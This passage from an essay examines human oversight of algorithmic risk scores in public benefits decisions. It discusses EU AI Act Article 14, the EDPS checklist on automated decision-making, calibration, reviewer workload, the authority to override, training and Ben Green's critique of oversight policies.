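| Interpret the output correctly | Reading 0.30 as 30 overpaid claims in 100 similar ones |
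| Disregard or override the output in any particular case | Continuing to pay a claim scored 0.70 |
| Interrupt the system | Halting suspensions while engineers repair a database |

The list applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so people can disagree about what a given system needs. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

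The requirement to interpret output correctly matters most for risk scores. It arguably implies that scores must be calibrated, since nobody can correctly interpret a score of 0.86 if only 70 in 100 claims with that score are overpaid. But Article 14 does not mention calibration, and a supplier could claim that a clear manual meets the requirement.

The provision on automation bias is weaker than it looks, because it requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the bias, and awareness may have little effect. In the experiments on the Wisconsin court's warnings, people who had read about a tool's limitations made no better predictions than people who had not.

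The list also omits knowledge of the person whose case it is, which the evidence on overrides suggests is essential. An official could have all five abilities, which all concern the system, and still see only the facts that the model used. Like the students in Zurich who corrected a model's predictions of test results, that official would have little basis for telling good scores from bad ones.

These rules do not yet apply to the welfare office. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. These are systems that the Act lists by their use, rather than AI built into products such as lifts or medical devices. The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14. Until December 2027, an EU office's duties to involve a human come mainly from the GDPR and national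 law.

### A confidence score that nobody has to check

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which recommended confidence scores in a 2025 paper, published more practical advice for EU institutions in May 2026. Its self-assessment form, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, includes a box for confirming that the system's outputs "are displayed with confidence scores".

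The checklist has no box for whether the scores are calibrated, overall or by group, or whether users understand them. The recommendation in the 2025 paper doesn't require calibration either. An institution could therefore tick the box with a number that is wrong for most of the people it describes.

The omission matters more because the EDPS also recommends a formal procedure for disagreements between a human and a "high-confidence" system, with a tie-breaker and, where necessary, a decision by senior management. Suppose the welfare office sends every disagreement above 90% confidence to a manager. If the model is overconfident and shows 95% for claims with a true risk of 70%, an official who wants to continue payment must now persuade a manager, which makes the decisions most in need of correction harder to correct.

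Other items on the checklist would partly fill the gap, including training on the system's capabilities, limits and known failures, and usability tests with representative users. An institution that took these seriously might find that its staff misread the score. It could also add to the checklist a recent comparison of scores with outcomes for each large group, and a short test in which officials say what a score of 0.30 means and what they would do with it.

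The EDPS also warns that a system which needs frequent human intervention to work properly is deficient and should not be used. This is sound advice for software that is supposed to get each case right, but it fits risk scores less well. If an office suspends every claim with a score of 0.70, staff will often have to correct the result, even if the score is calibrated. The defect in that case is the rule that suspends claims before anyone has reviewed them.

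### Time for each case

Suppose one official has an eight-hour day to review the 100 claims scored at 0.70. That leaves just under five minutes per claim, enough to reread the screen but not to reach an employer. If a call takes 20 minutes, the official can make 24 that day, which would prevent only three or four errors. Asking for an employer's letter on all 100 claims would prevent 14 errors, but calling about all of them would take one official about four days.

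There is little direct evidence on how much time reviewers need. The EDPS cites a 2017 study of aviation and similar settings, in which Cummings argues that time pressure can make automation bias worse. It also cites social media moderation, where workers have seconds to assess posts that software has flagged. Benefits officials work under different conditions, but time pressure could plausibly affect them in the same way, because looking for contradictory evidence is the first thing people skip when they are hurried.

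The checklist recommends a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks during oversight work. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, by contrast, internal targets rewarded the number of debt notices issued over their accuracy, according to the EDPS. Between 2016 and 2019, the scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued the notices for supposed overpayments. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but the EDPS says many processed them without a proper review, partly because of the targets. Robodebt matched records and did not predict risk, but a manager could set the same targets for officials who review risk scores.

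### Authority to disagree

Even officials who have time to disagree with a model may find it unwise to do so. The EDPS describes a case in Poland, where public employment offices used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. The algorithm used details such as age, education and work history. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to step in. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

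The Polish case shows that managers can in practice take away a formal right to override. A rule that regulates only the software would not address this. The case can't show how much the managers' pressure mattered, because so many things went wrong at once.

Even a well-meaning manager can discourage good overrides by judging them one at a time. Suppose an official reinstates the 28 claims with an employer's letter, 21 of which are sound. If the manager reprimands the official for each one that turns out to be overpaid, the official receives seven reprimands for following a good policy. An official who suspends all 100 claims receives none, because each wrong suspension looks like the model's mistake. Kentucky's judges may have faced a similar incentive, since a recommendation could shield them from blame.

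An office should therefore judge overrides in groups, by comparing the errors they prevent with the errors they cause. The checklist suggests that job descriptions explicitly state the power to override, and that operators be able to halt the whole system "without risk of reprisal". The power to halt is useful when a fault affects many claims, as it did in Allegheny County.

Staff with the authority to override a score may not use that authority for the claimant's benefit. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests first. An office that measures its staff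 by money recovered can expect them to override the score in ways that recover more money.

### Access to information the model lacks

Of the working conditions, access to information other than the score has the strongest evidence. It probably helped Allegheny's workers compensate for wrong scores, and the clinical history improved the radiologists' estimates.

To protect privacy, the EDPS checklist recommends hiding sensitive data that are "not strictly necessary" for the review. This is reasonable when an official would otherwise see a claimant's medical file for no reason. But a strict reading could hinder the review by leaving the official with only the fields that the model used, and the screen's designer can't always predict which detail will explain an unusual case. It would be better to hide sensitive data by default and let the official open them after recording a reason.

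The checklist also recommends that more than one person independently oversee decisions with serious consequences. If two officials each catch 45 in 100 wrong recommendations, and their misses are unrelated, together they catch about 70. If both see the same score and the same facts, they will tend to miss the same cases, and the second official adds much less. It is therefore worth having one of them decide before seeing the score. The EDPS suggests this as a way to reduce automation bias, and it gave the best results in Green and Chen's first experiment.

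### Training and feedback

The EDPS reports that police officers in the Basque Country began using a questionnaire called EPV-R to assess the risk of severe violence by a partner, and that judges later received the results too. Many officers and judges reportedly lacked the training to interpret the results, were unsure how to include them in a decision, and in some cases followed them uncritically.

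Training should include examples of the system being wrong. The EDPS cites research showing that people who experience failures during training show less automation bias afterwards. The welfare office could have new officials work through closed files in which the score was misleading, such as that of a claimant whose second job was missing from the records. According to the checklist, an update to the system can also make earlier training obsolete. If a new model uses employers' figures, for example, officials must stop lowering the risk when they see an employer's letter.

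Training has limits. The radiologists' mistakes suggest that it is easier to explain what a score means than to teach people how much weight to give it.

Officials also need to learn how their decisions turned out, but seeing outcomes one case at a time made people's estimates worse in Green and Chen's experiment. Airport security uses a more promising method called Threat Image Projection. The software occasionally inserts a fictional weapon into an X-ray image and tells the screener at once whether they caught it. This gives screeners practice with rare errors and measures how many they miss. The checklist recommends similar simulated anomalies for other systems, provided they don't harm anyone. The welfare office could insert altered scores into training files, but not into live claims.

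Complaints are an easier source of feedback, and the EDPS recommends using them to improve the system, but they cover only one kind of error. A claimant whose payment stops by mistake will often appeal, but nobody appeals against being overpaid. Officials who learned only from appeals would hear about the 30 wrongful suspensions but not about the 95 overpaid claims below the cut-off. They would also need results from random checks to judge whether they were too strict or too lenient.

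### Does requiring oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, who ran the bail and loan experiments with Yiling Chen, thinks lawmakers have relied on human oversight far too readily. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022), he examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other official documents. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input.

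Green finds fault with each approach. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. A right to human review after the decision requires the injured person to ask for it, often when the harm has already happened. Discretion does not help if people override good predictions and accept bad ones. In London, for instance, police officers judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Policies that call for "meaningful" oversight do not define it precisely, and Green argues that the components they suggest are either unlikely to help or very hard to achieve.

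This leads him to a second and more serious objection, that oversight policies legitimise tools governments should not use. All ten documents about controversial US risk tools in his survey emphasise discretion. The developer of COMPAS acknowledged that the tool could make mistakes and encouraged staff to override it. Allegheny County argued that its tool had few if any unintended harmful effects because workers were willing to use their own discretion. In *Loomis*, the court allowed an imperfect score partly because judges had discretion. Each defence depends on people catching the errors. If they can't, the tool stays in use, and the blame for its mistakes shifts from the vendor and the agency to the employee who could have overridden it.

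Green proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages, rather than banning algorithms or letting them decide alone. An agency must first explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. It must then publish this justification and obtain democratic approval before using the tool. Adding a human would not make a tool acceptable if it violates fundamental rights or is unsuited to the decision.

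Green's evidence that people can't oversee algorithms supports a narrower conclusion than he draws. Much of it, including his own experiments, comes from tasks in which people had little information that the model lacked. He mentions Allegheny County as an exception. The judges in Dane County also did better than they would have by following the tool's recommendations, though most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. People can improve on a score under some conditions, but a legislature shouldn't assume those conditions exist in every office.

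A different response is to keep human overseers and design the institution around their weaknesses. Laux calls this "institutionalised distrust", and the EDPS summarises his six principles. Organisations would have to justify using the system, rotate the people who supervise it, involve several people in decisions, limit each body's powers, let affected people go to court, and publish how well oversight performs in tests. The first and last are close to Green's proposal. The others deal with what happens after approval, when overseers grow used to a system or start to share their employer's interests. To prevent the shift of blame that worries Green, the EDPS also recommends investigating the whole system after a failure before anyone blames the operator.

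A public body may approve a tool on good evidence and not know that it has since gone wrong. It also can't know the details of each case, such as a claimant's letter from an employer. People still have to handle individual cases and watch for faults after approval.

Still, Green is right that an office that defends a risk score on the grounds that officials review it should have to show that they correct its errors. The welfare office could test its officials on closed files before it starts using the tool, publish the results, and repeat the test whenever the model, the forms or the workload changes. If the officials did no better than chance, the office would have to give them more information or more time, or stop describing them as a safeguard.
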